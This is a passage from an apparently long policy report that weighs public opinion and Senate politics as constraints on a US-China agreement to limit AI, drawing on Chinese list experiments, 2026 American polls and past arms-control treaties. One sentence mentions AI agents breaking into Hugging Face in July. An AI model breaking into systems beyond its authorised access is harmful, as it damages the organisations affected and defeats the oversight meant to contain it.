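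In the real experiment, the list method put trust in the central government at 76.7 percent, compared with 90.4 percent when respondents were asked directly. The gap suggests that 13.7 percent of respondents falsely claimed to trust it. Nicholson and Huang found a larger gap when they asked about the March 2018 removal of the presidential term limit, which allowed Xi to stay in power indefinitely. They compare their results with earlier estimates by Wenfang Tang, by Li, Shi and Zhu, and by Robinson and Tannenberg.

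| Researchers | Survey | Topic | Overstatement, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | Face to face, national, 2012–13 | Trust in the central government | 4 |
| Li, Shi and Zhu | Online | National leaders or central government | 28 |
| Robinson and Tannenberg | Online | National leaders or central government | 25 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Trust in the central government | 13.7 |
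| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Trust in local government | 5.3 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Support for removing the term limit | 22.6 |

These estimates are imprecise because each answer in a list experiment provides less information than an answer to a direct question. Nicholson and Huang's list result is consistent with a true level of trust in the central government anywhere from 56 to 97 percent, so direct questions could overstate trust by far more than 13.7 points or not at all. The evidence is stronger for the term limit, where support was 37 percent by the list method and 60 percent by direct questions. The list measure indicated that even people who had answered "neither support nor oppose" were mostly opposed, so people in China may sometimes give a neutral answer out of caution when they are opposed.

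Some researchers think Chinese citizens' fear of answering surveys honestly is exaggerated. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which Chinese respondents' answers were no more politically correct when they were told that the survey had links to the Communist Party. Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu found that Chinese citizens hold diverse views and are willing to share them despite the risks, according to CSIS's *Public Opinion in China*.

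All the list experiments in the table concern the government itself. People probably feel freer to discuss foreign policy, but when they do hold back, their answers shift toward what they think the authorities want to hear. Backing down at Scarborough Shoal goes against official policy, so the true share who would accept an exchange may be higher than 43 percent. Cooperation with the United States on AI has been official policy since May 2026, so later surveys may overstate support for it.

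Self-censorship affects experiments less than polls. If everyone exaggerates their approval of the government by the same amount, the difference between two randomly assigned groups stays the same. But an official justification may also show respondents which answer is expected, so part of the rise in approval in both Quek and Johnston's and Weiss and Dafoe's experiments could be obedience rather than persuasion. Obedience might be enough for Beijing, since people who hide their disapproval from a pollster are unlikely to protest. But obedience would be less reliable if protests began and people discovered how many others shared their anger.

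Another problem is that online samples may make the public look less willing to compromise than it is. Nicholson and Huang note that respondents to online surveys in China are usually younger and better educated than the population. These surveys also tend to miss rural people with little internet access. Weiss found internet users more hawkish than ordinary citizens, and younger people perhaps more hawkish than older ones. The Carter Center and Emory used quotas for age and region, but these correct only part of the problem.

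Researchers also cannot ask everything they would like to. Gueorguiev notes that restrictions on polling make it hard for anyone outside the state to survey Chinese citizens. Chubb's questions were part of a five-city questionnaire that also covered wildlife and pensions. An experiment asking respondents to imagine Xi letting American inspectors into a military data centre would be far more sensitive, and none of the surveys described here included anything like it.

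### From islands to computing power

Most of the experiments involve islands or reefs, which many Chinese people see as national territory. Few are as attached to the number of chips a laboratory may use. The penalty for the concession itself (s in Fearon's terms) is probably smaller for a technical limit on AI than for giving up an island. Beijing could also keep such a limit out of the news, which would be impossible if foreign soldiers landed on a reef.

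Chip controls could still turn AI into a grievance. In the CISS survey, 79 percent of respondents believed that the United States was trying to contain China's development. When asked why they supported retaliation against American tariffs, respondents most often chose "safeguarding national dignity". The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that respondents to its survey with Emory expected the United States to treat China as an equal in trade and were willing to make sacrifices for a balanced deal. An agreement to freeze both countries' computing power at current levels would apply the same rule to each but preserve an American lead. A Chinese nationalist could easily describe that as containment that China had agreed to.

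Some of Quek and Johnston's justifications would suit AI better than others. Beijing could present a limit as the act of a peaceful and responsible power, or accept one through the United Nations. The argument that restraint protects development might backfire. In a territorial crisis, restraint protects the economy from war, but a limit on AI could itself slow the economy, and the public is enthusiastic about the technology. Chinese leaders would need to argue that an accident with uncontrolled AI would do more harm than the limit, and the public rates that danger below decoupling.

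The finding about American threats probably carries over to AI best, because it concerns who appears to have forced the concession. Suppose China accepted a limit and an American president then told voters that chip controls had made Xi give in. Chinese censors could block the remark, but it would circulate among the officials and experts who follow American politics. Weiss found elites more hawkish than ordinary citizens, so these officials and experts may be less willing than the public to forgive the boast.

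## Opinion polls on AI, China and slowing down

Pollsters in the United States do not face the restrictions that limit surveys in China, and they often asked about AI in autumn 2026. Most American respondents wanted AI development to slow down. Opinion was much more divided when a question mentioned falling behind other countries, and Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with China.

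### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. In the poll, 64 percent believed that AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

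AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Respondents rated each goal separately, so these answers don't show which goal they would give up for another.

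Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to the Korean journalist 최 in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. It found that 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Another 14 percent preferred the current pace and 5 percent a faster one, according to El Balad, an Arabic-language news site.

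In the same poll, 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". El Balad reports that 81 percent put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate, while 69 percent thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China. If the pollsters asked everyone both questions, at least half of respondents held both views (81 + 69 − 100 = 50). These people would probably welcome an agreement that made AI safer without helping China, but might turn against it if they came to believe otherwise.

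A poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents to the Politico Poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk.

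Americans were already uneasy before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In February, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, even though 16 percent chose "not sure," according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. A president who wanted to limit AI could therefore count on some support even without another accident.

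### How the parties differ

| Question | Democrats, percent | Independents, percent | Republicans, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June 2026) | 71 | 59 | 66 |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76 | – | 54 |
| Keep rules for AI safety and data security (Gallup, 2025) | 88 | 79 | 79 |
| Oppose an AI data centre in their community (Quinnipiac, September 2026) | 85 | 76 | 55 |

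More Democrats than Republicans were worried about AI on every question in the table, but a majority of Republicans were too. The gap between the parties on the pace of AI grew from 5 points in the poll YouGov (2026) conducted from 29 May to 1 June to 22 points in AP-NORC's September poll.

Republicans may have moved towards Trump, who opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. But the two pollsters used different samples and wording, so the real change could be smaller. Results for one party are also less precise than results for the full sample. If AP-NORC reached about 700 Republicans, the margin of error for that group would be about 5 points, and the true share could be just under half rather than 54 percent.

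Among the public, Trump's own voters seem to constrain him most. In the Politico Poll, they were particularly likely to prioritise keeping a lead over other countries, including China. Many Democrats might approve of an AI agreement and still vote against his party, while Republicans who felt betrayed could decide not to vote. But the experiments on hawks and doves suggest that Republicans might forgive Trump more readily than they would a Democrat for the same terms.

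Neither party is widely trusted on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. Only 31 percent approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. Even among people who identified with a party, only about half thought their own party would handle AI better. Partisan messages may therefore affect opinion on an AI agreement less than they affect opinion on taxes or immigration.

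### How wording changes the answer

Polls appear to disagree about how much Americans want to lead in AI, in large part because pollsters differ in which answers they count.

| Pollster and date | Answers counted | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries | 79 |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Important to keep competing with China on AI | 69 |
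| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Extremely or very important to compete with China | Slightly under 50 |
| Pew, June 2026 | Extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI | 43 |

In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults, 43 percent rated American leadership in AI as more than somewhat important, and 22 percent called it not too important or not at all important. If nearly all of the remaining 35 percent called it somewhat important, about 78 percent considered it at least somewhat important, almost the same as the 79 percent that Gallup found. A senator who opposed an agreement could quote Gallup and one who supported it could quote Pew, although the two polls may have found much the same thing. Pew's 43 percent is probably the better guide to how many people would resent losing the lead.

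The options a poll offers also affect its results. In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, found that 64 percent of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. A year later, less than half that share chose Quinnipiac's option to stop until safety could be evaluated. Someone who wants AI to slow down may support a pause if a poll proposes one, but Quinnipiac also let people choose a slowdown. Support for stopping seems unlikely to have halved in a year of worsening accidents.

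Campaign groups pay for many AI polls. The public relations firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, according to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Another group, the AI Policy Institute, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, according to the institute's full *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Quinnipiac, which had no such cause to promote, found even higher support for independent standards, so there is no reason to dismiss the AI Policy Institute's figures. But the institute asked about American rules for American companies, and a voter who wants those may still reject a treaty with China.

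Support for caution also depends on how clearly the question states the drawbacks. In December 2025, Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that managed risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Hardly anyone objects to being careful, and the careful option did not mention any drawback. Respondents were split in The Politico Poll, which did mention falling behind.

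However, respondents do not always split when a question mentions a downside. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reports an April survey of registered voters. When made to choose, a majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. The results may differ because "stricter rules" sounds more reasonable than "slowing down", or because voters became more worried about China between April and September.

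### From slowing alone to an agreement with China

Most of these questions treat slowing down as something the United States would do alone. In an agreement, China would slow down too, which should win over some people who fear falling behind. But voters who expect China to cheat will see little difference between a joint slowdown and a unilateral one. Adding "if China did the same" to a question asks respondents to assume that China complies, so the results would probably overstate the support a president could count on for an actual agreement.

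As early as 2018, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked survey respondents whether the United States should try hard to work with China to make an AI arms race less dangerous, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the wording of the question, which listed joint work between laboratories and common safety standards as examples of cooperation.

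On average, Americans weakly agreed. They also weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and Zhang and Dafoe concluded that many people did not see cooperation and military investment as mutually exclusive. Their survey came four years before the chip controls and is too old to measure opinion in 2026, but it suggests that Americans could support both an AI agreement and a military build-up. Presidents have offered the Senate a similar combination to get nuclear treaties approved.

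Inspection would raise different objections. A voter who distrusts China might demand American inspectors in Chinese data centres but refuse to let Chinese inspectors into American ones. Support would then depend heavily on whose data centres the question mentioned first, so a fair poll question would mention both.

Selling chips to China helps it speed up, so there is no obvious reason for people to support the sales if they think AI is developing too quickly or want the US to stay ahead. Trump's argument that China will make its own chips if it cannot buy American ones might persuade some of them, so a poll that included it would probably find more support than one that did not. None of the figures above measures support for inspection or chip sales, and high support for slowing down is weak evidence of support for either.

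### Attitudes to military AI in nine countries

In January 2026, the research firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain and five other European countries for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

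Respondents judged six military uses of AI, three involving lethal force and three not. Within each set, AI either supported human decisions, acted with a human involved, or acted on its own. People preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones, and their support fell as the AI became more independent. In all nine countries, the least popular use was lethal force without human control.

The agreement Bessent described after Shenzhen, to keep humans involved in major military actions, therefore restricts the kind of military AI that both publics like least. Neither Trump nor Xi should expect much public anger over it. Chinese respondents may have been cautious, but people in eight other places also liked that kind least.

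Broader limits on military AI could be less popular. Jungherr and colleagues found that people did not categorically oppose military AI, and that hawks supported it more than doves did. Belief in the benefits of AI predicted support even better than hawkishness did. Broad limits could therefore be harder to defend in China, where people are more enthusiastic about AI than Americans are, although the survey found only moderate differences between countries.

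The researchers had expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but those people were more supportive of it. Some may think that if a technology is dangerous, their own country must have it. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat the fears in the September polls as support for arms control. A person who thinks AI could destroy humanity might want a treaty, or might want to make sure the United States develops it first.

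### Whether AI decided votes in the 2026 midterms

Before the midterm elections of 3 November, Quinnipiac found that 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails (Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026)). A question like this isolates AI from the other issues on which candidates differ in a real election.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. It also reports that pro-AI super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns, struggled to turn their spending into victories. Democrats who had taken hard-line positions on data centres won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows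 tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities of voters opposed having data centres built in their communities. But voters who oppose data centres can still choose a candidate for other reasons.

AI alone probably does not explain the result. Quinnipiac had Democrats ahead by 51 to 39 percent in late September, and its analyst Tim Malloy pointed to the economy and international conflicts as well as AI. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of about 80,000 voters, found that young voters were less likely to back House Republicans in 2026 than they had been to back Trump in 2024. AP-NORC had found people under 30 more worried about AI than people over 60, but young people may have had many reasons other than AI to turn away from Republicans.

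The arguments over data centres also had little to do with China. Malloy told WSHU that people were worried about the environment, noise and energy use (*AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*, 2026). The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that AI came closest to being on the ballot in local measures on data centres. Voters in Ohio alone passed 21 restrictions. Some measures banned or paused construction, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules.

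People who object to a data centre near their home may be happy to see one built elsewhere. The Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. Local opposition could therefore move computing power abroad without reducing it. Still, a president who wanted to limit computing power could point out that the limit would mean fewer data centres, which might win support from the 55 percent of Republicans who don't want one nearby.

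### How large the popular constraint is

Even a popular agreement can lose a president votes. Suppose 60 percent of voters support an agreement with China and 40 percent oppose it. If 5 percent of the supporters would switch their vote to the president's party because of it, the party gains 3 percent of the electorate (60 × 0.05). If 15 percent of the opponents would switch away, it loses 6 percent (40 × 0.15). The party then has a net loss of 3 percent of the electorate, even though the agreement has a 20-point lead in the polls. These numbers are invented, and the September polls don't show what share of each side would switch. Researchers could estimate those shares with a survey experiment that asks people how they plan to vote.

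The polls make it implausible that Americans would punish any president who slowed AI down, because so many people in both parties want that to happen. They are much weaker evidence that voters would accept a particular agreement, because respondents have not heard its terms or the attacks on it. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 32 percent of adults were not sure whether the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, keeping pace or falling behind. If a president signed a limit and a political rival claimed that it handed China the lead, many voters would have no settled view to check the claim against.

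## Arms control agreements before the US Congress

Even if most American voters supported an AI agreement with China, 34 senators could stop it from becoming a treaty. For past treaties, we can compare senators' votes with public opinion, because senators vote by name and pollsters sometimes asked Americans about the same agreement within days of the vote.

### How the Senate votes, and how presidents avoid it

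A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 votes can defeat it when all 100 senators vote. Because every state has two senators, those 34 votes could in principle come from the 17 least populous states, where fewer than one in ten Americans live. According to the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*, the delegates who wrote the Constitution in 1787 knew a similar supermajority rule from the Continental Congress, where nine of the thirteen states had to approve a treaty.

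Opponents can also stop a treaty without 34 votes. The Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act on a treaty, which then stays before the Senate from one Congress to the next, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains. Senators can attach conditions by a simple majority. Fifty-one of them could demand, for example, that American inspectors enter Chinese military laboratories while Chinese inspectors stay out of American ones. China would never accept that condition, so the president couldn't bring the treaty into force even with the Senate's approval.

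Presidents usually avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require. Treaties account for less than 7 percent of the international agreements the United States has made since the era of the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). The rest are executive agreements, which are legally binding but do not go to the Senate for that vote. Congress has usually authorised them in advance through an ordinary law. Presidents also make political commitments, which are not legally binding. The AI understandings of 2024 to 2026 are political commitments.

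The president would find it harder to agree to a binding limit on military AI without Congress's approval. A 1961 law forbids the president to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could dispute whether a data centre counts as an armament under that law.

The drawback of bypassing Congress is that the next president can withdraw from the agreement without its approval. Mulligan (2018) found general agreement in *Withdrawal from International Agreements* that a president can drop a political commitment, or an executive agreement based only on presidential powers, without asking Congress. Treaties are not necessarily safer, because the Constitution does not specify how to end one. The executive branch has long claimed that presidents can do so alone, and courts have declined to settle the question.

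### SALT II, 1979

SALT II capped the number of long-range missiles and bombers on each side and banned new launchers for land-based missiles. American critics objected most to the concession that let the Soviet Union keep about 300 very large missiles of a type the United States did not have. Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

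Henry Jackson and Howard Baker were the best-known opponents of the SALT II treaty, but it also had opponents on the Armed Services Committee, who leaked a draft report sharply criticising it, according to *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year*, a press report from late 1979. Others hoped to improve the terms. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance warned them that after seven years of negotiation they could not realistically expect terms more favourable to the United States (NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.L.T. push in Senate*).

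Carter offered a larger defence budget to win over Sam Nunn, and shortly before signing SALT II he also approved the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, his administration insisted that the United States would need all its planned defence increases even without the treaty. If that was true, the increases were not really concessions to win support for the treaty, but officials had reason to say it even if it was false.

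The full Senate never voted on SALT II. On 3 January 1980, Carter asked it to delay because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The invasion probably ended the chances of a treaty that was short of votes but not yet hopeless. General Edward Rowny, who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks and opposed the result, recalled that the treaty had about 55 votes and had been "dead in the water" for months (the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*), though an opponent might well remember it that way. In late October, *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* (Guidry, 1979) reported that the treaty had cleared what might be its last major obstacle in the Foreign Relations Committee.

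Both countries nevertheless kept roughly to its limits until 1986, even though Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty as "fatally flawed".

### The INF Treaty, 1988

Reagan's own agreement passed much more easily. In December 1987, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States gave up missiles it had only recently stationed in Western Europe and let Soviet inspectors into American sites, although the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles.

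Objections to the INF Treaty came mainly from Reagan's right. Some Republicans feared that without the missiles it banned, Western Europe would be exposed to larger Soviet armies. Senators also remembered that his administration had reinterpreted an earlier missile-defence treaty to allow more testing. In return for their approval, they attached a condition that no president could reinterpret the INF Treaty without the Senate's consent, but they did not ask for money. Reagan's military build-up was already under way, so he did not have to do more to establish a reputation for toughness.

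The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 93 to 5 on 27 May 1988, although Democrats held the majority and Ronald Reagan, who had signed it, was a Republican. Four of the five opponents were Republicans. Despite this margin, Donald Trump was able to withdraw from the treaty in 2019 without a Senate vote, after accusing Russia of violating it.

### The test ban, 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have banned all nuclear test explosions. The United States had not tested since 1992, so ratification would have meant giving up an option it was not using. Republican opponents objected to making this restraint permanent and legally binding, because they doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests and thought that old warheads might one day need testing. Many said they still supported the American moratorium on testing and could imagine approving a different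 ban later, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999).

President Bill Clinton had already committed about $4.5 billion a year to maintaining warheads without explosive testing. Four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs also supported the test ban treaty, as Vice President Al Gore pointed out in International Information Programs' *Gore Statement on US Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty* (1999). But the Senate had no sceptical specialist like Nunn with whom Clinton could agree terms for ratification.

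President Clinton's allies also misjudged the effect of publicity. In July 1999, all 45 Democratic senators wrote to the Republican leader, Trent Lott, to demand hearings on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Lott and Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, suddenly scheduled a vote instead (Acronym Institute). Democrats then realised they would lose and tried to postpone it. Talks on deferring the vote, probably until 2001, collapsed on the final day, even though some of the treaty's Republican critics also wanted a delay, according to USIS's *Congressional Report, Wednesday, October 13* (1999).

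On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it, and Robert Byrd answered "present" (the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999)). Clinton promised to continue the moratorium, so the United States kept making the concession but lost its chance to inspect other countries' test sites. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* counted this loss among the main harms of the vote. The inspections would have begun only after China and several other countries had also ratified the treaty.

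### New START, 2010

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It did not require either country to destroy any warheads, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward* noted. To avoid controversy, its negotiators relied on verification techniques from the earlier START treaties and left the United States free to develop missile defences, according to Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote*. Jon Kyl and other Republicans still argued that the treaty would constrain missile defence, and they wanted more money for nuclear weapons.

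The $85 billion that Obama promised for nuclear modernisation was the total he planned to spend on the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads, not additional funding as RFE/RL (2010) described it. His administration pledged in May 2010 to increase this spending by $10 billion over ten years, according to the Arms Control Association. In November, after consulting Kyl, he offered to request another $4.1 billion over five years (Air & Space Forces Magazine). The increases total about $14 billion, or one-sixth of the $85 billion, and Obama might have wanted some of the increase anyway.

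Kyl tried to make the promise binding by proposing a condition that required the president to certify that he intended to speed up the design of two nuclear facilities (Congressional Record (2010)). But a president can honestly certify an intention and later change his mind. In 2012, the administration postponed the Los Alamos facility by at least five years, while the treaty stayed in force. Senators who supported a limit on computing power in exchange for promised cyber defence funding would face the same risk, because the funding would depend on future budgets.

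The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, with 13 Republicans in favour. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes and had six to spare. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senate Ratifies New START* incorrectly gives the requirement as 67.

### The Iran nuclear deal, 2015

The Iran deal was further from two-thirds support than any of these treaties, but it still took effect. Iran agreed to cut back its nuclear programme and admit more inspectors. In return, the United States and other powers agreed to lift many sanctions and let Iran continue enriching some uranium. Allowing enrichment became the most controversial American concession. Every Republican senator opposed the deal, along with four Democrats and the Israeli government.

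Obama treated the Iran nuclear deal as a political commitment rather than a treaty. Congress responded with the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which required him to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran for review, whether or not it was legally binding. The Senate passed the act 98 to 1. Accepting this review was Obama's largest concession to Congress. He also offered Israel more military help and promised to keep sanctions related to terrorism, but he negotiated no budget deal like the one for New START.

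Congress's review of the Iran nuclear deal required opponents, not supporters, to win the votes. A treaty needs the support of 67 senators, whereas the Iran deal's opponents had to pass a resolution against it. They needed 60 Senate votes to end debate and then two-thirds of both chambers to override Obama's certain veto. On 10 September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate, and the 42 who voted against saved the deal through a filibuster, the use of unlimited debate to prevent a vote. If Obama had submitted the same terms as a treaty, those 42 votes would have left him 25 short.

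| Agreement | Senators in favour | Needed for a treaty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1979 | About 55, by Rowny's estimate | 67 | No vote |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | 93 | 66 | Approved |
| Test ban, 1999 | 48 | 67 | Rejected |
| New START, 2010 | 71 | 65 | Approved |
| Iran deal, 2015 | 42 | 67 | Took effect without a treaty vote |

The Iran nuclear deal was vulnerable because it depended on who was president. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that Obama's successor could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Xi's officials can expect a later president to revoke an AI commitment that Trump makes alone, so they have reason to avoid giving up anything in exchange that would be slow or hard to get back.

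### Whether senators followed the public

The test ban is the clearest case of senators departing from public opinion. In a Pew Research Center poll taken days after the Senate rejected the treaty, 47 percent of Americans opposed the decision, 26 percent supported it, and 27 percent took neither side. If senators had divided in the same proportion as the Americans who took a side, about 64 would have voted for the treaty (47 ÷ 73), three fewer than the 67 it needed, so the two-thirds rule would still have defeated it. But only 48 voted for it, and most of the shortfall arose because senators were more hostile to the treaty than the public was.

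Republican senators did not follow conservative voters either. Gallup found later that month that conservatives supported the treaty by 51 to 40 percent, yet only four Republican senators voted for it. The others may have thought that opposing it carried little electoral risk. Only 49 percent of Pew's respondents were aware of the vote, and those who had heard something about the senators' reasons were somewhat more sympathetic to the decision. All five Republican senators who lost their seats in 2000 had voted against the ban, but so had nearly every other Republican, so their defeats are not evidence that the vote hurt them.

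Large majorities of Americans supported the INF Treaty, and most supported New START. The Senate approved both treaties, but we cannot tell from these votes whether senators were following the public or had reached the same view for other reasons.

Polls on the Iran deal gave contradictory results. In July 2015, an ABC News and Washington Post survey that summarised the terms found 56 percent in favour and 37 percent against. In September, Pew asked about the deal without describing it and found 21 percent in favour and 49 percent against. By May 2018, 63 percent of respondents to a CNN poll wanted to stay in the agreement, but Trump withdrew the United States from it that same week, as he had promised his supporters during the 2016 campaign.

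Most Americans told pollsters they wanted an agreement to limit nuclear weapons, but many had no opinion of SALT II. Senator Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader, supported the treaty even though West Virginians sent him many letters and petitions against it, as he had supported the Panama Canal treaties despite similar opposition (the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*). People who write to a senator are usually angrier than people who don't, so the letters are weak evidence of what most West Virginians thought. But Byrd's support for the treaty shows that a secure senator could go against the voters he heard from most.

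### Party, merit and events

Party polarisation explains part of the pattern. As New START neared approval, its leading Democratic supporter, John Kerry, said that in the Senate of 2010 "70 votes is yesterday's 95" (KUNC's *In Win for Obama, New START Clears Senate* (2010)). But opposition did not rise steadily. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26, rejected the test ban two years later, and eleven years after that gave New START far more votes than the ban had received.

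Differences in substance between the treaties also seem to have mattered to some senators. Seven Republicans who voted against the test ban in 1999 voted for New START in 2010, among them Susan Collins, Olympia Snowe and Richard Lugar. Both treaties came from Democratic presidents, so party loyalty alone can't explain why these senators changed sides. Lugar had spent much of his career on arms control, and in 2010 he worked with Kerry on conditions about missile defence and modernisation, which Senator Johnny Isakson called the "two contentious points" in the Congressional Record. The test ban was permanent, whereas New START expired after ten years unless the presidents extended it. A limit on AI with an end date might likewise be easier to approve, especially as nobody knows what the technology will look like in ten years.

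Obama's spending on nuclear weapons is another possible reason for the seven votes, but it is hard to separate from the treaty's merits. A senator worried about ageing warheads could reasonably judge New START safer with the money than without it. Events can also change how senators judge a treaty. The invasion of Afghanistan made Soviet promises look worthless, even though the text of SALT II had not changed. A Chinese attack on Taiwan, or a large Chinese cyberattack, could do the same to China's promises in an AI treaty awaiting a vote.

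The effect of the president's reputation is even harder to isolate. A Republican hawk signed only one of the five agreements, and it was the only one to pass easily. The other four came from Democratic presidents. This pattern fits the hawk's advantage that Mattes and Weeks found in their experiments, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Republican senators resist Democratic presidents. Only a treaty from a hawkish Democrat or a dovish Republican could separate the two explanations.

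Five well-known agreements are also a poor guide to how often the Senate blocks presidents. According to Whitney, in *The President as Chief Diplomat*, senators have approved hundreds of treaties since the 1790s and rejected fewer than two dozen. Most of those approved were routine, and presidents seldom submit treaties they expect to lose, so the low number of rejections does not show that the Senate is a weak constraint. The five cases are better evidence of what is possible. Senators rejected the test ban even though most of the public wanted it, and the president carried out the Iran deal despite opposition from most senators.

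### The end of New START

New START had Senate approval, but it expired on 5 February 2026, after Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had used its only extension in 2021. Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits informally for another year. Trump rejected the offer the day the treaty expired and proposed a "new, improved and modernized Treaty" instead (Antonov, Trevelyan and Landay, 2026, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*). He called New START "badly negotiated" (DW, 2026). Its expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without legally binding limits for the first time in decades.

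Days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Any such deal had ended by October, when the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Садитесь, тройка!* that the two countries had no informal understanding and were not negotiating a replacement for New START. Kommersant attributed Trump's refusal to Washington's unwillingness to limit its own weapons while China built more. There is little sign that he feared the Senate or the voters, and keeping the limits informally would not have required a vote.

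Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not agree on any limits. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China still wants the United States and Russia, which each have more than 5,000 warheads, to make large cuts before it accepts any limit on its own arsenal of more than 600.

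If Trump negotiates a new treaty, on nuclear weapons or on AI, he will face a Senate with 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans from January 2027 (KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026)). Even if every Republican supported it, he would need 23 Democrats. Reagan won over far more than that in 1988, but the Senate was less polarised then. A Democratic president facing the same Senate as Trump would need at least 11 Republicans, two fewer than Obama persuaded in 2010.

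## Four case histories of open and hidden concessions

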